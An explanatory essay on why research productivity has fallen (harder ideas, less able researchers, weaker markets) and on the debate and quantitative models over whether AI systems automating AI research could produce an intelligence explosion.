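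Asterisk magazine reports more detail from the study's first version, published in 2025. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50 percent since 1977, though the figures vary too much to be sure of any increase. The number of breakthrough patents per dollar of research spending had tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles later ones, as with the telephone and the typewriter. The increase in breakthrough patents makes it harder to argue that firms were just patenting more trivial inventions.

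However, the stock market value of the average patent had fallen. Asterisk suggests that markets have become worse at rewarding good technology. It cites Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that less productive US firms had gained market share from more productive ones, and Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, who found that lagging firms have become less likely to catch up with the leaders.

### What a patent can measure

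A patent shows that an examiner accepted an invention as new and not obvious, but not how much the invention improves anything. Many useful ideas also never become patents, because firms keep them secret or patent law does not cover them, as with mathematical theorems.

The number of patents depends on the law as well as on the number of inventions. In 1982 the United States created a special court for patent appeals, which made patents easier to defend. *The Patent Paradox Revisited* (Bronwyn Hall and Rosemarie Ziedonis, 2001) found that semiconductor firms roughly doubled their patents per dollar of research over the next ten years. The firms wanted many patents to bargain with if a rival sued them. A change of that size could produce the whole 50 percent rise that Asterisk reports, even if researchers had become no better at inventing.

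The number of patents can also grow when diminishing returns are strong. If each improvement is a smaller step than the last, as in Charles Jones's model of recipes, patents per researcher could stay steady while proportional progress per researcher falls. The tripling of breakthrough patents counts against this explanation, but only if a patent identified as a breakthrough by its wording brings as much economic progress now as it did in 1977.

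Weaker markets more plausibly explain the fall in research productivity in recent decades than the whole fall since the 1930s. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity fell only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s, and firms could perhaps have become that much worse at using ideas. For weaker markets to explain the full 41-fold fall, firms would have to get less than a fortieth as much growth as before from ideas of the same quality.

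### Less able researchers

Research productivity could also fall because the average researcher has become less able. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, point out that the share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the people best suited to research were already doing it, most newcomers would be less productive.

Ekerdt and Wu tested this with people who moved into or out of research, assuming that research was a close choice for them. Those who left had earned less than the researchers who stayed, and those who entered had earned more than the graduates who remained outside. Borderline researchers therefore seem to be worse at research than the average researcher. Using a model fitted to these earnings, they estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more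 people went to college.

Bloom and colleagues thought they had allowed for less able researchers, who earn less and so add less to spending. But they count researchers by dividing spending by the average graduate's pay. If the average graduate has also become less able, that pay is lower than it would otherwise be, so a less able researcher still counts as a whole one. Pay may also be a poor guide to ability. Guzey and colleagues note that Steve Wozniak, who designed the first Apple computers, earned about $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 22 percent more than the average male graduate.

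Some of the evidence does not depend on earnings. In a 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu compare inventors by the decade of their first patent. In any given year, those who started in the 2010s received about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. Scientists and engineers in a survey of young people that began in 1997 also scored lower on a US armed forces aptitude test than those in a survey that began in 1979. Other workers showed no such decline. Ekerdt and Wu warn that the later inventors may have had less experience, or more to learn before they could do their best work.

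This decline, unlike diminishing returns to ideas, should stop when the share of people in research stops rising. Bloom and colleagues' method attributes the decline to β, which makes predicted long-run growth too low. Ekerdt and Wu find that correcting for this makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high. In the formula λn/β, the correction has the same effect as lowering β from 3.4 to about 1.8.

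### Older beginners, narrower experts and larger teams

Benjamin Jones tested his theory of the burden of knowledge on US patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. Each decade, inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years and team size grew by about 17 percent. Inventors also became less likely to switch fields between patents. As his model had predicted, fields that built on more earlier patents had larger teams and narrower specialists, but their inventors did not start later.

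The delay is longer among Nobel prize winners and famous inventors. Jones found in *Age and Great Invention* (2010) that those at the end of the twentieth century began producing important work about eight years later than those at the beginning, and did not make up for it by producing more after middle age. Teams have also grown outside industry. Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi found in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007) that the average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000.

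Studies document the burden of knowledge well, but not its effect on growth. Late starts account for little of the fall in research productivity. Starting eight years later shortens a career by about 19 percent, so the field needs about 1.2 times as many people to do the same work. Narrower expertise could matter more, but its effect is harder to measure. Larger teams don't necessarily mean fewer inventions per person, since people can belong to several teams. Fort and colleagues found no fall in patents per unit of research.

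### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, used citations to measure whether new work replaces older work or builds on it. A paper's disruption score is the average of the scores given to later papers that cite it, its sources or both. A later paper scores +1 if it cites only the original paper, −1 if it cites both the paper and its sources, and 0 if it cites only the sources. If ten later papers cite only the original paper, four cite both and six cite only its sources, the disruption score is (10 − 4)/20, or 0.3. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62.

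Across 45 million papers, the average disruptiveness score fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010. Scores across 3.9 million patents also fell steeply after 1980. The yearly number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same, but they became a much smaller share of the total as it grew.

Much of the reported decline in disruptiveness may result from gaps in the databases. *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst et al., 2024) points out that a paper gets the maximum score of 1 if the database lists none of its references, because later papers then can't be recorded as citing those references. Such entries are more common among older papers, and most of the originals that Holst and colleagues checked did have references. They attribute the decline to these entries. Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a statistically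 significant decline remains when the entries are excluded.

Even a real decline in the scores would be weak evidence that ideas are harder to find. Reference lists have grown longer, so a later paper is more likely to cite at least one of the same sources, which lowers the score even if the science has not changed. The scores also do not measure how much an idea improves productivity.

### Ideas, people and output

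Nobody has measured all the causes of falling research productivity together, but these estimates show roughly how much of the fall comes from declining researcher ability. Bloom and colleagues find that productivity fell 8-fold between the 1960s and the 2000s, which is three halvings. The decline in ability that Ekerdt and Wu estimate, over a slightly longer period, accounts for about one of those halvings.

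Trouble turning ideas into output accounts for a 1.7-fold fall if it caused the whole decline between the 1980s and the 2000s, and less if it caused only part of it. We can attribute the remaining fall, of between 2.4-fold and 4-fold, to ideas being harder to find. On these figures, the growing difficulty of finding ideas caused between two fifths and two thirds of the total decline, less able researchers caused about a third, and trouble turning ideas into output caused at most a quarter.

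The share attributed to ideas is what remains after subtracting the other two shares, so it also includes duplicated work, narrower expertise and any progress that the statistics miss. It would be smaller if we counted narrower expertise as a problem with people. The division also relies on a single estimate of ability, and we have no similar estimate for the years before 1960.

Chips provide the best evidence that ideas became harder to find. Their density depends on what manufacturers can build, so slow adoption elsewhere in the economy can't explain why each doubling took more research. The lowest estimate for the whole industry is an 8-fold rise in research effort. If the ability of chip researchers also halved, that would still leave a 4-fold rise to explain.

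## Which human limits apply to machines: the arguments

Part of the fall in research productivity comes from the people who do research rather than the ideas they look for. That part might disappear if machines did the research, and some writers since the 1960s have argued that progress would then explode.

### Good's argument

The statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity (Good 1966, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*). Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an *intelligence explosion*. He thought somebody would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (organism.earth,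 *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

Even if each machine can design a better one, an explosion doesn't necessarily follow. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 percent better, the second designs one that is 5 percent better, the third 2.5 percent, and so on. The machines keep improving forever but never get more than about 21 percent better than the first. Good's argument works only if the gains don't shrink in this way. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this assumption the *proportionality thesis*: an increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If the thesis holds and every round takes equally long, growth is exponential. It becomes explosive if the rounds get shorter or the percentage gains get larger.

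Good also compared the machine with one person at a time, but engineers work in large groups and use tools that other people made. A machine could be better at design than any one of these people and still achieve less than all of them together.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the size of the gains as an open question. His example is the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. The reaction doubled every two minutes when each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and it would have died out if the average had been slightly below one. The physicist Enrico Fermi understood uranium well enough to predict when the reaction would sustain itself, but nobody understands intelligence that well.

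### Why human history may be a poor guide

Farming, science and computers all made people more productive, but nobody could use the gains to enlarge human brains or speed up neurons. An AI system that does research could use its gains to improve itself, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much faster than any in human history.

Machines may have an advantage in speed. Some discoveries have to come one after another, since nobody could invent the transistor before people knew about electricity, and adding researchers can't always shorten the sequence. Computers can get through very long sequences of steps. If people had talked nonstop for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion remarks. Yudkowsky estimates that a 2013 processor could perform a hundred times as many steps in a day, though each step is much simpler than a remark.

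Fast thinking helps less when researchers have to wait for experiments. Yudkowsky accepts that astronomers who thought twice as fast might still be held up by the shortage of telescope time. But he points out that most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that most fields are limited by thinking rather than equipment. This is good evidence about research at its present speed, but it doesn't show that equipment would keep up if researchers thought a thousand times faster.

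Yudkowsky later put rough numbers on this in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but used the same computers, progress might be 50 times faster. If the rest of their work took as long as before, a 50-fold speedup would mean that thinking now takes about 98 percent of the time. If it takes only 90 percent, even infinitely fast thinking would make research just ten times as fast. But Yudkowsky expects the researchers to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner, which would raise the limit.

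Yudkowsky also hoped that reasoning could replace some experiments. In 2013 he suggested that if a machine could work out the shapes of proteins by reasoning alone, molecular factories might soon follow. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of single protein shapes in 2020, but there are still no such factories. AlphaFold also relied on experiments, because it learned from more than 100,000 structures that people had measured in laboratories over half a century. Yudkowsky had a far more capable machine in mind, so this doesn't refute him.

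### How badly people work together

In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves with advice from several strong young players. He won after four months. Yudkowsky argues that the crowd would have made better use of its numbers if its members could copy chess skill from one another. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the crowd's online discussions, and he conceded that this greatly weakens the example. The crowd also played far better than its best members could have played alone, so the game is evidence that cooperation helps.

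Yudkowsky makes the same argument about science. He thinks the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although there were many more scientists in the later period. Ideas may have become harder to find, or discoveries may have to be made one after another, and he admits that either would hold back machines too. He prefers to blame scientific bureaucracy, which a single AI system might avoid, but says the sociology of science is not his field.

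The evidence on computer chips counts against bureaucracy as the main cause. Chip firms competed hard and had a clear goal, yet each doubling of density took more research than the last.

Other human inefficiencies are harder to dispute. People sleep, spend years at school and communicate through slow speech, and most aren't researchers. The mathematician John von Neumann's brain was not much larger than average. Yudkowsky infers that seven billion human-sized brains could achieve far more than humanity does if they all worked as well as von Neumann's and could share thoughts directly.

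### Progress from many contributors

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one machine or one team could overtake everybody else, because innovation comes from so many people. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes fifteen of his reasons. For example, Hanson argues that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and that brains, like cities, work well because of many good details rather than one clever design. A team that found one brilliant trick would still have to improve all the other details.

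Hanson's main comparison is with firms. In a conversation with Open Philanthropy (2016), he said that Google's advances in software gave it a large advantage in its own industry, but a small one relative to the world economy. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he adds that three things are each rare: sudden large advances, advances that improve many abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A reader replied that the first two would tend to occur together, because a machine that could improve itself might make fast progress in many areas at once. If so, the combination is more likely than the rarity of each one suggests.

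The studies of scientists' deaths give Hanson some support, since a star scientist's coauthors wrote fewer papers after the star died, but other people made up the difference. But Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who complained that Hanson's citations are much weaker than his confident wording suggests.

Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, replies that one person can advance the frontier for everyone, as Einstein did while working in a patent office. He adds that people who built a machine of that ability could run a million copies of it, which nobody can do with a brilliant human. The point about copies is a good reply to Hanson even if Crivello is wrong about geniuses, because if progress needs many contributors, the copies could be those contributors, provided they don't all contribute the same thing.

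Hanson argues against one team overtaking the world, not against faster growth for the world as a whole. Yudkowsky cites Hanson's own prediction that machine intelligence would make the world economy double in a month to a year.

In 2022 Hanson saw little reason to change his mind. He wrote in *Foom Update* that AI systems at the time did almost nothing to improve themselves, and that the best were not far ahead of the second and third best. The first observation is out of date, since AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI.

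### A civilisation that already improves itself

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, argued in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in books, computers, language and other people. In his view, civilisation might design an advanced AI, though no single person could. Civilisation therefore already improves its own intelligence, and a machine with a better brain would just be another contributor.

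Chollet thought that this process had produced only linear progress. He judged that physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000. He had earlier argued in *The Singularity is not coming* that science in general was advancing linearly even though the number of scientists was growing exponentially.

Yudkowsky, writing for MIRI, replies that world output has plainly grown exponentially, and Crivello says the same of income per person. They are right about output, but Chollet mostly meant discoveries, and a steady flow of discoveries can produce exponential growth in output if each one raises productivity by a similar percentage. Exponential growth isn't an explosion, either. A better objection is that growth rates rose for centuries before 1900, so Chollet's self-improving civilisation did accelerate while better technology was still increasing the population.

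Chollet also argued that a superhuman AI could not develop an AI greater than itself, just as no single person can. Yudkowsky replied with the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. Generations of players had built up knowledge of the game that no individual could have reinvented. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself for three days and surpassed all of those players.

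This shows that a machine doesn't always need what a civilisation has learned. But Go is an unusually easy case, because its rules never change and a program can play millions of games without contact with the outside world. At the other extreme, doctors have to test a new drug on patients. AI research lies in between, since a computer can score a new model automatically, but only after somebody has used computing power to train it.

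Yudkowsky also asks why Chollet's argument wouldn't equally prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, since both depend on their surroundings. One possible answer is Hanson's view that humans pulled ahead mainly by sharing what they learned. A species can acquire that ability only once, so a better brain might not bring a second gain of the same size.

Yudkowsky takes this answer seriously but doubts that humans have crossed every important threshold, since, for example, they still can't transfer a complete skill from one brain to another. He also suggests that the printing press brought larger gains than speech or writing had. However, printing did not quickly bring modern growth. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022), Hanson notes that language, writing and electronic communication did not seem to change the growth rate at the time either, though they may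 have made later changes possible.

### Harder problems

The philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and a change of angler doesn't replace them. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he therefore calls the growing difficulty of discovery "a feature of problems, not agents". US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s, and Thorstad sees no reason why machines would be exempt from this kind of decline. He does concede that machines can handle large amounts of knowledge better than people, so the burden of knowledge would hinder them less.

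Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Turing, who could design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of the field, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains would continue through many rounds of improvement.

Computer chess also provides evidence. Programs' ratings rose in a straight line for over thirty years while computing power grew exponentially, according to a 2018 blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre. If designing AI systems is like this, machine intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly.

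Like the measurements of human research, this argument depends on the choice of unit. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64 percent of the time, so every 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Neither the rating nor the odds measure how well a program designs other programs, which is what Good's argument depends on.

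Thorstad is right that machines would not make the easy discoveries available again. But he also says that diminishing returns are not a claim about how much research machines can supply. In terms of Charles Jones's equation, Thorstad is describing β, while Good and Yudkowsky are relying on more and better researchers. If λ is 1 and each doubling of the idea stock also doubles the effective number of machine researchers, growth is explosive when β is 0.2 but not when it is 3. The fact that ideas get harder to find therefore can't by itself rule out an explosion. Thorstad concludes more modestly that an explosion is possible, but that its defenders haven't given strong enough reasons to expect one.

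### The limits one by one

Yudkowsky and Hanson agree on a useful test, which is to ask, for any advantage claimed for AI, why people don't have it, and for any human limit, why it wouldn't apply to AI. The table covers the second question.

| Human limit | Effect of software | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Removes it | People can store a trained model and run it again years later |
| Training time | Weakens it | Each new model needs training, but its copies don't |
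| Copying of skill | Removes it between identical copies | A copy has every skill of the original; a different model has to learn them |
| Bandwidth | Weakens it | Machines can exchange data much faster than people talk, but still have to process it |
| Duplication | Leaves it, and may make it worse | Identical copies tend to try the same things |
| Harder ideas | Leaves it | Earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries, though a lighter burden of knowledge helps |
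| Waiting for experiments | Mostly leaves it | Crops and patients take as long as before, though simulations can replace some tests |

Copying makes the biggest difference between people and machines. The British laboratories that tried to build a TEA laser from written instructions failed because the experts couldn't write down everything they knew. If a machine had learned the skill, its owners could copy the skill without knowing which details mattered. In Joseph Henrich's model, a group that loses nothing in copying can keep a difficult skill with only one learner.

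However, identical copies may share the same blind spots. Suppose each of ten researchers has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem. If they think independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. If they are copies that start with the same information and reason in the same way, the chance is still 10 percent. Copies would also be poor at checking each other's work. Three independent reviewers who each miss a fifth of errors will together miss fewer than one in a hundred, but three with the same blind spots will still miss a fifth.

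Real copies would fall between these extremes, because a model's answers vary by chance and people can give each copy different instructions. More variety would require different models, which couldn't copy each other's skills directly. Sharing thoughts directly can also reduce variety. In Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd's remedy game, members of fully connected groups all followed the same early success and missed the best remedies. Yudkowsky imagines thousands of Einsteins who can read each other's minds, but they might all share Einstein's objections to quantum mechanics.

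### A single jump or lasting faster growth

Removing a limit can raise the idea stock without permanently raising its growth rate. In the earlier field with 1,000 experts and 400 people in training, those 400 could also do research if nobody needed training. With λ at 1 and β at 3, the idea stock would end up 12 percent above its previous path, and growth would return to its old rate.

A single jump in research effort can still produce enormous progress. Suppose ideas are growing by 2 percent a year, and machines suddenly multiply research effort by 1,000, after which it stays constant. With the same λ and β, the idea stock would almost quadruple in the first year. After ten years it would be more than eight times its original size, but growth would have slowed to about 3 percent a year and would still be falling. People living through the first year would reasonably call it an explosion.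 So Yudkowsky could be right about how much progress human limits prevent, and Thorstad could still be right that rapid growth wouldn't last.

To keep growth higher, machines would have to change λ, β or the growth rate of the number of researchers. A lighter burden of knowledge would lower β. In the earlier example, undoing the effect of narrower expertise would raise long-run growth from 2 to 3 percent.

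Machine researchers could also multiply faster than people. Clancy, in *What if we could automate invention?*, assumes that the human population grows by 0.7 percent a year however large the economy is, whereas a larger economy can build more robots. In his example, each step of progress brings ten times as many robot inventors, while the next step requires only twice as many. This would restore the population feedback, with robots in place of people. But the result depends on his illustrative numbers, and if each step brought only twice as many inventors while the next required ten times as many, progress would slow even with robots doing all the research.

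## Models and measurements of AI systems improving AI

In Charles Jones's equation, growth keeps speeding up only if new ideas bring in enough new researchers. New ideas once did this by increasing births, but they no longer do. AI software could restore this effect, because if researchers halve the computing power that an AI system needs, the same computers can run twice as many copies of it.

### AI labour in Jones's equation

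Let C be the computing power available for research, and let A now stand for the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research work AI does per unit of computing power. The amount of AI labour is then L = C × A. Ord puts this into Jones's equation in place of the number of researchers:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δ C^λ A^(λ−β). If computing power stays the same, growth speeds up whenever λ is greater than β, because more efficient software then adds research labour faster than further improvements get harder to find.

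The table gives the effect on the growth rate when the efficiency of the software doubles.

| β | Fixed number of human researchers (any λ) | AI researchers, λ = 1 | AI researchers, λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | falls by 13% | rises by 74% | rises by 23% |
| 1 | halves | stays the same | falls by 29% |
| 3 | falls to an eighth | falls to a quarter | falls by 82% |

We can apply this condition by measuring only the ratio λ/β. In Jones's equation, steady growth is λn/β, so dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives this ratio. It is the *return to research*, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, and it must be above 1 for an explosion to occur.

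*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects earlier estimates of this return, including 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. All are far higher than the roughly one-third that Jones found for the US economy, but most are too uncertain to tell whether the true value is above or below 1.

The condition also assumes that AI does all the research. Suppose people and AI systems can do the same work, and AI supplies a tenth of it. Doubling the software's efficiency then raises total research effort by only 10 percent. An explosion is possible only if the AI share multiplied by the return to research is above 1. With a return of 1.89, AI would have to do more than 53 percent of the work.

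Progress can speed up even if this condition isn't met, because computing power is growing too. If computing power grows at rate n, and β is greater than λ, efficiency eventually grows at λn/(β − λ). With λ at 1 and β at 1.2, that is six times the growth that human researchers would produce if their number grew at rate n. But this growth isn't self-sustaining, because it would stop if companies stopped adding computers.

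Ord points out that all this describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### How long one round takes

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI companies improve their systems in rounds. They design a model, train it, and only then use it to help design the next. In his work on generation time, Ord proves that when improvement comes in rounds, capability can become infinite at a finite date only if it grows without limit as the rounds continue and the rounds shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite time.

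He takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Suppose AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point the speed would be infinite. If the times shrank more slowly, as 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the speed would be finite at every date, however much each round increased it.

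Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds of improvement can become arbitrarily short. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and designing a better way to train models takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains would soon run out.

If each round of improvement must take at least some minimum time, efficiency can't become infinite in a finite time, but it can still grow enormously. Suppose each round doubles efficiency, the first takes a year, and each later one takes half as long as the one before.

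| Months since the start | Efficiency, no shortest round | Efficiency, rounds of at least one month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 4 | 4 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 16 |
| 24 | infinite | 32 |
| 36 | – | 131,072 |

Ord expects something like the last column if each round keeps bringing the same percentage gain. Growth would speed up while AI shortened the rounds, then continue at a fast exponential rate, and finally level off as the room for improvement ran out. He adds that even a constant tenfold speedup could be dangerous, because it would bring a decade of progress every year.

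Human research has a much longer generation time than AI research, because each new scientist needs more than twenty years of education. An AI company spends months training a model and can then run as many copies as its computers can support. If better software doubles training efficiency, the company can either train an equally good model in half the time or train a better one in the same time.

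### Fifteen percent per point

Cunningham and colleagues test whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to accelerate without outside help. They multiply the strengths of three links: how much research improves software efficiency, how much software efficiency improves model capability, and how much model capability increases research. Progress accelerates on its own if the product is above 1.

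They set the return to research at 1 because AI software efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability on an index that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmark tests. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 percent.

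Hardly anyone has measured how much each point raises research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff put their gain from AI at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling the software's efficiency raises research effort by only about 48 percent, so the improvement would fade without more people or computers.

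Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated their gain. The gain also applies only to the human part of research. By one estimate, researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model, and most of the rest is computing. If each input's share of the cost measures how much it matters, making people four times as productive raises total research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point.

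But an average over 16 points doesn't show whether the effect rose rapidly at the end. If the first eight points made staff only 10 percent more productive, the last eight must have made them 3.6 times as productive to reach fourfold overall. That is more than 17 percent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing.

The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast software is becoming more efficient. The table uses estimates they cite and keeps their other assumptions.

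| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Rise in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, even 9 percent would be enough to make AI progress self-sustaining. The finding that it isn't yet self-sustaining therefore depends on which of the widely differing published estimates is used, and on a survey of one company's staff.

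The feedback could also be strong for a while and then weaken. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, training would still use half as much computing power as before, so efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts, because AI helps most with tasks where a computer can quickly check the result. For the same reason, AI systems might get much better at improving software without getting much better at other work.

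### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers equal one brilliant researcher. Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do the work of a leading AI researcher, and expects the same of copies of a weak model. He therefore divides research into many tasks and separates *capability*, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

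An explosion needs both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks people still do limit progress. Improving only capability spreads the same amount of AI labour, from the same computers, over more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates that AI systems become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the number of researchers at leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. This gives an efficiency return of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1.

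Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Time horizons have doubled about every four months since 2023. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to better software, and excludes the rest, which he attributes to more computing power. The resulting capability return is 3.45, well above the threshold.

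Because each of these inputs is uncertain, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from a plausible range.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent figure depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The simulations are more useful for finding out which measurements matter. An explosion occurred in 85 percent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest gains in efficiency, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

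The estimated capability return is large but uncertain. METR's longest tasks take humans only 16 hours, so the calculation assumes that the same pattern holds for projects that take months. The tasks also mostly test software skills, whereas research includes choosing which questions are worth asking.

### Why the two estimates differ

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is too weak for an explosion, while Tadepalli finds that an explosion is about as likely as not in his simulations. Their figures for the return to research are nearly the same, 1 in one calculation and 1.07 in the other. The main difference is that Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI has recently raised research effort, whereas Tadepalli calculates what happens after AI has taken over nearly all the tasks.

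Both could be right. In the simple case where people and AI do the same work, a return of 1.07 is enough for an explosion only if AI does more than 93 percent of the research. Below that share, each improvement adds too little labour, even if the loop would sustain itself later. A low reading today is weak evidence that the loop will never become self-sustaining. But if the true return were 0.95, only slightly lower, growth would slow even after AI had taken over all the research.

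Tadepalli's calculation also leaves out the computing power needed to run experiments and train new models. If either need limits research, an explosion is less likely than in his simulations.

### Limits on computing power

Experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, and the final training of its models used 10 percent, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the number of AI researchers at a company rises a hundredfold and its computers stay the same, each researcher has a hundredth of the computing power for experiments. More efficient software reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size. Researchers could also run smaller experiments, but these help less if an idea that works in a small model often fails in a large one.

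The most important unknown here is how far extra thinking can replace experiments, and nobody has measured it well. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu looked at how AI companies divided their spending between researchers and computers as prices changed. Their results were inconclusive, since they were consistent both with researchers and computers being good substitutes and with more of one being little use without more of the other.

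Training may be a tighter limit. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much improvements to AI software between 2012 and 2023 reduced the computing power needed for training. The improvements they could account for multiplied efficiency by 6,930, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. The rest multiplied efficiency by about 2.6 over eleven years, or 9 percent a year. If efficiency grew that slowly, Tadepalli's efficiency return would be about 0.1 instead of 1.07, far too low for an explosion.

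However, these figures come from a period when computing power was growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers then had good reason to look for methods that work best in large models. With a fixed number of computers, they might look for different improvements. So although the estimate shows that past progress depended on larger training runs, future progress may not depend on them.

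AI companies can also use revenue from better models to buy more computers. This second feedback loop takes longer than changing software because it requires making chips and building data centres. Local opposition can slow it further. In the United States, developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Even if AI research explodes, the rest of the economy may not follow. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which every product requires many tasks and people are slow to improve at the tasks that machines can't do. Machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people, so most growth has come from automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have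 lost 87 percent of the productivity growth that followed.

Automating only some tasks raises output much less when the remaining tasks are weak links, meaning that a shortage of them limits total output. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy. In one model, if AI did all of that work in unlimited quantities at no cost, total output would rise by about 2 percent or less under most of the assumptions tested. Doing the same for all mental work, which makes up a third of the economy in the model, would raise output by less than a fifth in the main case. If people could more easily make up for a shortage of one task with more of another, the same automation could raise output by half or more than triple it.

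Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If they can never do 5 percent of tasks, unlimited automation of the rest raises output about 3.6-fold, and growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5 percent. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. Jones concludes that a large acceleration requires automating the vast majority of weak links (the tasks that limit output), which delays the gains.

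In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation also speeds up the search for ideas. In one of the two main scenarios, AI continues the past pattern of automation, and growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy starts improving as quickly as the computer industry has, and income becomes infinite around 2060.

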